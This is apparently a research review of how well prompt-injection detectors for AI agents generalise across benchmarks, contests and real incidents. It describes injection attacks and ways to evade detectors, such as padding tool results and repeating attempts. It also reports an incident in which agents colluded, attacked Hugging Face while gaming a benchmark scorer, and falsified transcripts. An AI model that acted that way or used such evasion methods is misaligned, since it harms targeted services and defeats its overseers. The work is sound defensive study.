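AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a retailer and an airline, both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. The data contained no planted attacks, so every output was benign by construction. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack template and labelled those outputs benign.

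τ-bench has no slots for attacks, so Liu put InjecAgent's instructions into product names, which sellers on a marketplace could write. The third test was BIPIA, with attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign cases on each benchmark, then reported recall. Choosing thresholds on the test data favours the detectors, and the AgentDojo figures are also less stable than they look. Each of three attack templates produced 339 outputs, of which 144 were injected, so the 585 benign outputs appear to be the same 195 counted three times. If so, a detector can falsely flag only one distinct output at a false-positive rate of 1%. One judge had a recall of 55.3%, but a few high-scoring benign outputs made its threshold so unstable that the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Thresholds on τ-bench are more stable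 because it has 1,533 benign outputs.

### Which detectors transferred

The following table gives each detector's false alarms at its default threshold and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its benign outputs.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
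|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
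| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The first four detectors caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, although different teams built the two benchmarks with different tools and output formats. Horizon-Labs did best on both. Wolf Defender's result on AgentDojo may not be independent, because its developers evaluated it on a benchmark derived from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't published its training data. The two judges also transferred, with recall between 54% and 78%. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, can't have memorised AgentDojo because it finished training before AgentDojo existed.

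PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, came thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of detectors the same way and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which means those two agree on the order of about 64% of pairs. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, and the test can't rule out moderate agreement.

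False alarms were much more predictable, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. The outputs that triggered them contain no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message stating only that the tool had updated a password. An operator who tested only on ordinary prose wouldn't have expected these false alarms, since ProtectAI v2 flagged just 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

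The low scores on BIPIA are partly due to the kinds of attack it contains. AgentDojo's attacks are all requests for an action such as a payment, while some of BIPIA's are requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these harmless requests, but no other approach caught more than 39%. An operator who wants to stop only harmful actions could reasonably discount those misses.

### Searching the training data for the test

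PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for BIPIA's text. The search ignored capitalization and spacing, and looked for the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 of each host text. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. It also contained 31% of the clean emails.

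PIGuard's developers therefore followed the usual rule of not training on test attacks. Liu's main results use only the test half, which lowered PIGuard's recall from 97.9% to 95.1%. But both halves come from the same generator and are inserted into the same kinds of host text, so the lower figure shows only that PIGuard works on new examples from a source it was trained on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a similar check by a detector's own developers. They removed a contaminated category from one test set, and recall fell only from 0.806 to 0.784. In another set, the model had seen some of the examples, and removing them hardly changed its recall of 0.999. The developers still decline to treat 0.999 as an independent estimate.

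A search for exact text gives a lower bound on the overlap between training data and benchmarks. If a benchmark worded the loan attack "Every loan application requires" and the training data worded it "All loan applications require", the search would find no match, although the detector had in effect trained on the test. The search would also miss attacks from the same template with different openings, and anything in data that the developers kept private. Only two of the fifteen detectors had published enough for a search. For the other one, Horizon-Labs, the five public sources of planted injections contained no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain its lead, but the sources could still contain paraphrases.

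Overlap doesn't necessarily help a detector either. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than parts of tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings. The comparison rules out a large benefit from having seen the strings, but with only about 90 outputs containing the nine unfamiliar attacks, it could easily miss a benefit of a few points.

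Other evaluations infer overlap from a drop in performance, which is weaker evidence. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a newer set, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors tests for jailbreaks, and Fomin found that ProtectAI's detector flagged no plain harmful requests, so the change of task alone could explain the zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and reports a 57.2% degradation on novel prompts. It suggests that contamination may be responsible.

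### Three causes of a drop

A detector can do worse on a new test because the attacks are new, because the benign behaviour is new, or because the old threshold no longer fits. New attacks require new attack examples in training, new benign behaviour requires ordinary data from the operator's own agents, and the threshold only needs to be reset.

| Cause | Change in the scores | Effect on AUROC | Test that isolates it |
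|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks | Attacks score lower | Falls | Change the attacks and keep the benign cases |
| New benign behaviour | Some benign cases score higher | Falls | Plant the old attacks in the new environment |
| Threshold no longer fits | Attacks and benign cases shift together | Stays the same | Compare AUROC with recall and FPR at the old threshold |

Recall and the FPR at the old threshold aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Many benign cases would cross the threshold if every score in the new environment were 0.3 higher, but also if the detector mistook a new kind of benign output for an attack. The AUROC distinguishes the two because it depends only on the order of the scores, which a uniform shift doesn't change. The causes can also occur together, and a tester who changes the attacks and the environment at once can't tell how much each contributed.

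In one test, Liu changed only the attacks, adding five more templates to the same AgentDojo tasks with apparently the same 195 benign outputs. Recall at a 1% FPR changed by about ten points at most. Horizon-Labs, for example, rose from 82.2% to 87.9%. By comparison, changing the benchmark shifted some detectors' recall by more than 50 points. However, the added templates weren't very new, since two of the five were variants of one already tested.

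PIGuard's poor performance on AgentDojo seems to come largely from false positives. At its default threshold, it caught 92.6% of BIPIA's attacks and 73.1% of AgentDojo's, but its FPR rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. Holding the FPR at 1% on AgentDojo required a threshold so high that almost no attack exceeded it. A new threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the AUROC had dropped from 0.99 to 0.83. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs lowered the FPR at the default threshold to 6.7% with about the same recall, which also suggests that PIGuard reacts to how the outputs look. Even then, recall at a 1% FPR was only 3.0%.

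### How detector papers test generalisation

Developers could run such tests before release, but few do. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent runs, including those of DriftNet and AgentDrift. In the test sets that contain both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies make up 16.5% to 86.3% of the cases, and no evaluation varies this share. At 86.3%, a detector that flagged every case would have an F1 of 0.93. Only four of the eleven report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

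Of the eleven papers Abbasi and colleagues found, six report neither a test on a second benchmark nor a within-target test, which trains and tests a detector on the target benchmark to check that the benchmark's attacks can be learned. The other five report only partial tests. For example, Trajectory Guard's external test sets contain no benign runs, so they can measure recall but not false alarms. Praetor's benign runs come from one benchmark and its attacks from another, so a detector could infer the label from differences between the benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues did not register a protocol for their search and may have missed some papers.

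In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a detector called MCPShield on recorded tool calls from the RAS-Eval benchmark. Attacks made up 86.3% of the detector's test set. Zavrak compared a random split with one in which no task appears in both training and test. A version that read only each call's tool name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of the response had an AUROC of 0.898 on the random split and 0.640 on unseen tasks. The AUROC of a version that read the content of arguments and responses fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. RAS-Eval's tasks use different subsets of tools, so a detector can learn which tools belong to the attacked tasks. The 0.640 is uncertain because it averages three runs of about 16 test tasks each, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

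This split keeps everything else the same. Eight models produced RAS-Eval's benign runs but only one, GLM-4-Flash, produced the attacked runs, so the detector could partly be recognising that model's prose. Zavrak found that tool names, codes and lengths didn't reveal which model produced a run, but couldn't rule out that the content did. The other two test sets have no shared task structure, so Zavrak split them at random. One pools several sources, and 832 of its 1,939 benign runs come from a source with no attacks. Zavrak therefore doesn't present the AUROC of 0.971 on that set as evidence of generalisation.

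*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) held out more from training. Its detector, AgentRedGuard, screens the responses of business services such as Gmail and Jira. The paper's attacks avoid open commands to ignore instructions. In one, a note in a customer record says that a vendor's "routing" has changed and that account summaries should now go to an outside compliance address, much like the fake policy in the loan case. Two language models from Anthropic wrote the training attacks.

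AgentRedGuard caught 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) on four services, including Slack and Salesforce, that had been left out of its attack training data. Three versions of the detector were then trained, each without one of the three main types of attack. Recall on the missing type was 87.0% for misleading links in the agent's reply, 88.6% for text slipped into a message, and 81.7% for substituted recipients. AgentRedGuard also caught 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks by two models from other companies, and 88.2% of attacks that start in one service and cause harm in another.

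These results are evidence that the detector transfers across services, attack types and writers, each tested separately. But the attacks share phrases such as audit-log entries, and domains such as compliance-relay.io. Dingeto and Leeney describe these as repeated surface signatures that a small classifier can pick up. Holding out Slack doesn't remove such a signature from the training data. False alarms were also tested less strictly. The detector flagged none of 110 realistic benign responses, but these came from the same services as the training data, so the test doesn't show whether a new service would cause false alarms. For the versions trained without one attack type, Dingeto and Leeney report only recall.

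They also found a shortcut that testing on held-out services had not revealed. Another version of the detector, which read the user's request along with the response, scored perfectly on the held-out test. But it flagged 80% of benign responses when they were paired with requests from the attack scenarios, because it had learned which requests came with attacks. Retraining it on mixed pairs removed the leak, but the detector then no longer benefited from reading the request.

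Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 133 attacks. Liu had found that the same small version caught 61% of AgentDojo's attacks, most of which give the model explicit orders. The difference is most likely because the attacks were new, but the threshold may have contributed. Dingeto and Leeney used the default threshold for every detector and don't report AUROCs. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on their benign responses, so a lower threshold might have caught some attacks.

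### Rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift's synthetic runs for tests that the eleven evaluations had left out. They trained five detectors:

- a behaviour model, with ten features such as the number of steps and the length of tool results, but no tool names
- a combined model, which adds a count of each tool
- a sequence model, which reads the tool names in order along with the ten features
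- a step-embedding model, which copies DriftNet's architecture
- a word-frequency model, which reads the full text of each step

They fixed each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training runs. They also tested AlignmentCheck, the language-model judge that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, with its own decision rule and without training it on either benchmark. The test had 831 attacked runs and 825 others, of which 225 were hard negatives. From the measured rates, they calculated what each detector would do if 2% of sessions were attacks:

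| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| Word frequency | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 15 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

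Despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879, the combined model would give an analyst about twelve false alerts for every true one. Its precision also depends on the mix of benign cases. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every benign case were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. Corpus authors choose the proportion of hard negatives, so correcting a published precision only for the attack rate can leave it wrong by a factor of three.

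### Unseen tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested how much the detectors depend on familiar tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names at test time. The runs stayed the same, so neither new attacks nor new benign behaviour could explain a drop. With every name hidden, the sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the combined model's from 0.879 to 0.787, while the behaviour model, which doesn't use tool names, stayed at 0.830. This reversed the ranking of the three models. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48% known tools, so an agent that had replaced half its tools could need a different detector from the one that scored highest on the benchmark.

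The sequence model represents every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" token. No training run contained that token, so the model never learned how to treat it, and its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random fifth of the tool names with the unknown token during training, the FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794. Performance with familiar tools did not get worse (AUROC 0.943).

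They then left out one of AgentDrift's five domains at a time, along with all its tools. The step-embedding model still ranked runs well, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959, but its threshold transferred poorly. Its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web domains. In the other two domains its recall fell instead, to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. The word-frequency model kept an AUROC of at least 0.980 in every domain, and AlignmentCheck with Llama kept one of at least 0.829.

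An operator without labels can try to repair a threshold by collecting local runs and choosing the value that produces a tolerable number of alerts. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain. The combined model's false positive rate fell from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%, depending on the sample. When they assumed an attack rate of 2%, the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27%. Resetting the threshold limits the number of alerts, but it can't fix a model that fails to rank attacks above benign runs.

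Excluding the test set's fictional users from the training data caused no detectable drop in AUROC in any of 25 combinations of detector and random split, and neither did testing on new tasks. The first result suggests that these detectors gained little from AgentDrift's leak through user identities. The second shows that a task-disjoint split isn't always a hard test. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so new tasks don't introduce new tools as they do in RAS-Eval.

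The detectors that ignored text relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected result cut the combined model's recall from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence model's from 68.2% to zero. The step-embedding model kept 53.1%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

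In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded AgentDojo runs, in which five real models had attempted the tasks. They used 2,294 runs in which the attacker had succeeded and 392 runs without an attack. They also trained each detector on AgentDojo itself and tested it on its user tasks that the detector hadn't seen.

| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
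|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequency | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, and a poorly fitted threshold can't explain AUROCs this low. Most of the detectors could learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks reasonably well (second column), so the attacks weren't simply too hard to detect, though the behaviour model was weak there too. The attacks, benign tasks, tools, origin of the runs and definition of a successful attack all changed at once, so this test can't show which change mattered most. One GPT-4o model also produced 81% of the attacked runs. That imbalance doesn't explain the failure, because the combined detector's AUROC was still only 0.486 after the models were reweighted to match the benign runs.

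The word-frequency model gives the best clue to what the detectors had learned. In AgentDrift, the string "2026" appears in 74% of benign training runs and 85% of resisted attacks, but in 5% of successful attacks and no hard negatives. The successful attacks evidently came from templates that rarely mention the date. Masking names and removing digits hardly changed the model's AUROC on AgentDrift, because many other words carry the same information. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no benign run, so a rule that looked for them would have an AUROC of 0.998.

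AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC on the same AgentDojo runs of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't read tool results, so an injection's fixed phrases and length couldn't help it directly. It was also fairly good at ignoring unsuccessful attacks, flagging 21.2% of them with Llama and 6.3% with Claude, compared with 30.8% for the word-frequency model trained on AgentDojo. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

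Good ranking did not always produce usable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of benign runs, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of those attacks and 3.8% of benign runs, for a precision of 32.0% at the same rate. That estimate is based on only 392 benign runs, and its interval extends from 20.3% to 59.1%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was only 5.4%.

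Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the trained detectors failed because they were trained on a single benchmark, rather than because the task can't transfer. Horizon-Labs's results are consistent with this. Its developers trained it on several public datasets of injections in documents and tool responses, and it ranked first on two agent benchmarks that weren't in its training data. But it screens single tool outputs, so its success doesn't show that more varied data would make a detector trained on whole runs transfer.

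## Attacks written by outsiders: competitions, red teams and real incidents

The attacks in all of these re-tests were fixed in advance and did not depend on the detector being tested. Recall on such a test estimates the probability that detector D flags an attack drawn from some distribution P, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. An attacker who gets feedback abandons what D blocked and builds on what it missed, so the attacks come from a distribution that depends on D. More samples from P do not measure recall on that distribution. Two detectors tested against such attackers also face different attacks, which makes their recall hard to compare.

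Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. If a detector catches a share r of attempts (its recall) and the attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts gets through with probability 1 − rⁿ. At a recall of 99%, the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a fairly clean measurement of what new attacks can do. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against this agent using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks. AgentDojo's strongest published attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack did so 81% of the time.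 The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, although they were written for office tasks.

CAISI then repeated each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The agent must therefore have resisted some of the tasks nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting results by task because an average doesn't show this.

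These percentages measure how often agents were hijacked. They can't be converted into a detector's recall, because a detector can flag an attack that hijacks the agent or miss one that fails to.

### A contest with detectors in place

*LLMail-Inject* recorded both outcomes. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant whose user had asked for something harmless, such as a summary of recent messages. They won a level if the assistant retrieved their email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent an unauthorised message with the right recipient and content. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases. They knew which defence each level used, learned which stages each submission had passed, and faced no penalty for failing.

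The detectors were a commercial text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. Some levels combined all the defences. Others had only spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the agent's benefit and flags nothing. The platform also recorded what the agent did with flagged emails. The first phase had these results, rounded:

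| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Agent called the email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Recipient was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

About 24,400 submissions beat the agent completely, and the detectors flagged 88% of them. The share must be higher on levels with a detector, because every submission to a spotlighting level counts as not flagged. The organisers infer from the tool-call rates that attackers had to trade effectiveness against stealth. This is plausible, but the unflagged submissions also include harmless emails that contestants sent to probe the defences, which would lower the success rate even without such a trade-off.

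After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on every distinct submission that had made the agent call the tool. Recall here excludes resisted attacks. They also measured false alarms on 1,000 Enron emails:

| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | FPR on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
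| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The classifier and the probes used different thresholds for recall and for the Enron emails, so their rows don't show performance at a single threshold. The judge raised no false alarms on the contest's synthetic emails but flagged one in twenty Enron emails. At that rate, if one email in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct.

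Contestants still beat this judge fairly often. On the retrieval level where attackers also had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 31.8% of the teams that tried got an attack past the judge, compared with 60.0% for the text classifier and 16.6% for all the defences together. This is consistent with a recall of 99.4%, since if each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of passing, there is an even chance that at least one of 116 attempts will pass. The pooled recall also doesn't really measure how well the judge detects attacks adapted to it, because contestants wrote many of the attacks to beat some other defence.

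*LLMail-Inject* therefore also counts attempts. Successful teams failed an average of 89 times before first beating the text classifier, 159 times for TaskTracker and 506 times for the judge. These averages understate the work because they leave out teams that gave up. The number of failures also varies widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge. The averages are still a more informative measure of protection than recall, because they give some idea of how much effort an attack takes.

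In the second phase, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks and strengthened the other defences. No submission then beat the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Too much changed at once to credit any one improvement, as *LLMail-Inject* acknowledges. The organisers also suggest that the attacks became harder to detect, which was true for the text classifier. However, both versions of TaskTracker in the table caught a larger share of attacks in the second phase than in the first. Attacks shaped by one set of detectors can be easier for another to catch, so claims about how hard an attack is to detect need to specify the detector.

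The contest covers a narrow range of harm. On three of its four retrieval levels, every attacker tried to send the same word to the same address. A detector trained on the data could learn that address, much as a detector trained on AgentDrift could learn ext-audit.com.

### Contests against agents alone

The larger public contests had no separate detector. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI systems, held one in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. Attacks placed in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. This difference matters when choosing a corpus because many of the public datasets used to train detectors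 consist of typed prompts.

A later contest covered only indirect attacks and added the condition that the agent's final answer to the user show no sign of the harmful action it had carried out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program checked the agent's action, and a language model usually graded its final answer. An action missing from the final answer still appears in the tool calls, where a detector can read it. The paper leaves open whether monitoring the agent's reasoning or activations would expose such attacks.

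The rates depend on how contestants spent their time as well as on the models. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Contestants could also see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which few real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is more positive, arguing that contests show how defences will hold up against real adversaries. Contests do show this better than fixed benchmarks, but most real attackers would have less information than the contestants did.

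The strength of a collected attack depended on the model it was written for. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 95 publicly released attacks all succeeded against Qwen but transferred to no closed model. A developer who tests a detector on them is using outsiders' attacks, but probably some of the weakest.

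Large totals can also contain much repetition. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but their data still included 63 nearly identical attacks by a single contestant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A detector that catches 62 of those 63 has done something closer to passing one test than passing 62. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, likewise warns that when a red team reports more attacks, they may be the same attack repeated.

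Repeating the contest is one way to keep the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the indirect contest through August 2026, followed by a three-week public bounty for injections against production agents.

### Injections on the live web

People plant injections on the web for their own reasons rather than for a prize, and many of these injections are unlike contest attacks. In the crawl data that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the confirmed injections, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8%. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. An operator can use this to try to keep AI crawlers away, which has little in common with trying to redirect a customer's payment.

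Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. The models had no tools that could cause harm, so these figures measure how often injections affected summaries, not how often they would make an agent take harmful actions.

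Security companies have found more dangerous examples. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two reports published that April. Forcepoint researchers found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. Google repeated a scan of archived web pages and saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought templates shared across domains suggested organised tooling.

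Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, observed an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The reviewer was doing a detector's job, so an injection that beat the agent would also beat the detector. A language-model judge that reads untrusted text may face the same risk.

Some attacks on agents contain no text for an input classifier to read. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. People downloaded the compromised version nearly 47,000 times in three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The article's headline is based partly on a catalogue by OWASP, a software security organisation, which links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk. That figure counts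 categories rather than incidents, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much of a corpus should consist of injections.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest agent attack on record in 2026 involved no prompt injection or other instructions planted by an outsider. In July, OpenAI was running agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat the benchmark's automated scorer.

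AgentDrift has nothing comparable. Its runs have one agent and 3 to 11 steps, and its rules also allow the label "hijacked" only after a step in which attack text arrives. If an agent attacked another company without having read any attacker's text, its whole run would be labelled benign. A detector trained on the corpus could be expected to miss such a run, so a customer who bought it to protect against dangerous agents would not be protected from this danger.

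A corpus with longer runs would not be enough either. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. A detector that scores each trajectory separately would cover each participant's share of the work but miss the campaign. It also could not rely on the transcripts being accurate, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. AlignmentCheck, which compares actions with the user's request and needs no injected text, might have flagged some of the individual runs, but this is a guess because Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on injections.

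One incident at one company can show that a kind of failure exists and that a corpus omits it, but not how common the failure is. It also makes a poor labelled dataset. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. Some of the communication was missing from their data. The motive was also uncertain at first. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents in the incident were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR later judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

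### Missing cases and missing denominators

Incident records contain only the attacks that someone noticed. Suppose attackers carry out 100 clumsy attacks and 100 careful ones, and victims notice half of the clumsy attacks but only one in twenty of the careful ones. The record will contain 50 clumsy attacks and 5 careful ones, so 91% of recorded attacks will be clumsy, although only half of all attacks were. A detector that caught every clumsy attack and no careful one would have a recall of 91% on the record but 50% on all 200 attacks. The web studies have the same bias. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, and some of Forcepoint's alerts were triggered by familiar openings such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

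The records also don't give π, the term in the precision formula that, for a detector of hijacked runs, is the share of an operator's runs that an attacker hijacks. The figure of eight in a million is a rate per web page, and agents don't visit pages at random. Google's 32% is a relative increase in another count of web content. Neither figure gives π for a bank's agent that reads invoices. Incident reports also lack a matching sample of uneventful runs, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

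The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Such logs would make the count of known incidents more complete. Estimating a rate would also require companies to publish how many runs they examined and how thoroughly, and the estimate would still leave out undetected incidents.

### Determined and ordinary attackers

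*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Detectors that specialists can defeat probably still stop most attackers. In *LLMail-Inject*, successful teams failed dozens of times on average against even the weakest detector, although they knew what they were facing and had feedback on every attempt. A criminal sending emails to a company's agent usually gets no such feedback, and each failure may alert an analyst, who can block the sender.

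Evidence from the web gives this reply some support. A few templates account for most known injections, and neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated campaigns. A detector that recognised only stock phrases would stop many of these injections. But the searches were best at finding stock phrases, so they can't establish that most attackers are unsophisticated.

The reply is weaker when attackers can copy one another. An ordinary attacker doesn't need 506 attempts if someone else has made them and shared the result. CAISI's attacks worked in environments their writers hadn't used, and the contest emails from *LLMail-Inject* also worked on newer agents. When the organisers replayed the emails without the detectors, GPT-5 mini made unauthorised tool calls in 47% of cases and GPT-5 in 22.8%. Those rates are probably high because the replayed emails had already worked on another model,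 but attackers would also choose to copy attacks that had already worked.

How long a detector stays useful against ordinary attackers therefore depends partly on how quickly its developers learn of a successful attack and update the detector. None of the contests measured this directly. The second phase of *LLMail-Inject* came closest because its defences were updated between rounds, but contestants had only five weeks and attacked only one kind of agent.

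## What planted faults showed in intrusion detection, software testing and fuzzing

Contests and incident records are slow and incomplete sources of attacks, so developers will keep planting their own. Researchers have already compared artificial data with real data in network intrusion detection, software testing and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to find bugs), and they reached quite different answers about whether planted faults can stand in for real ones.

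### The DARPA corpora

In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested network intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation* calls the resulting data the first standard corpora for this purpose. Real traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory generated its own. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) compares this traffic to that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of hosts.

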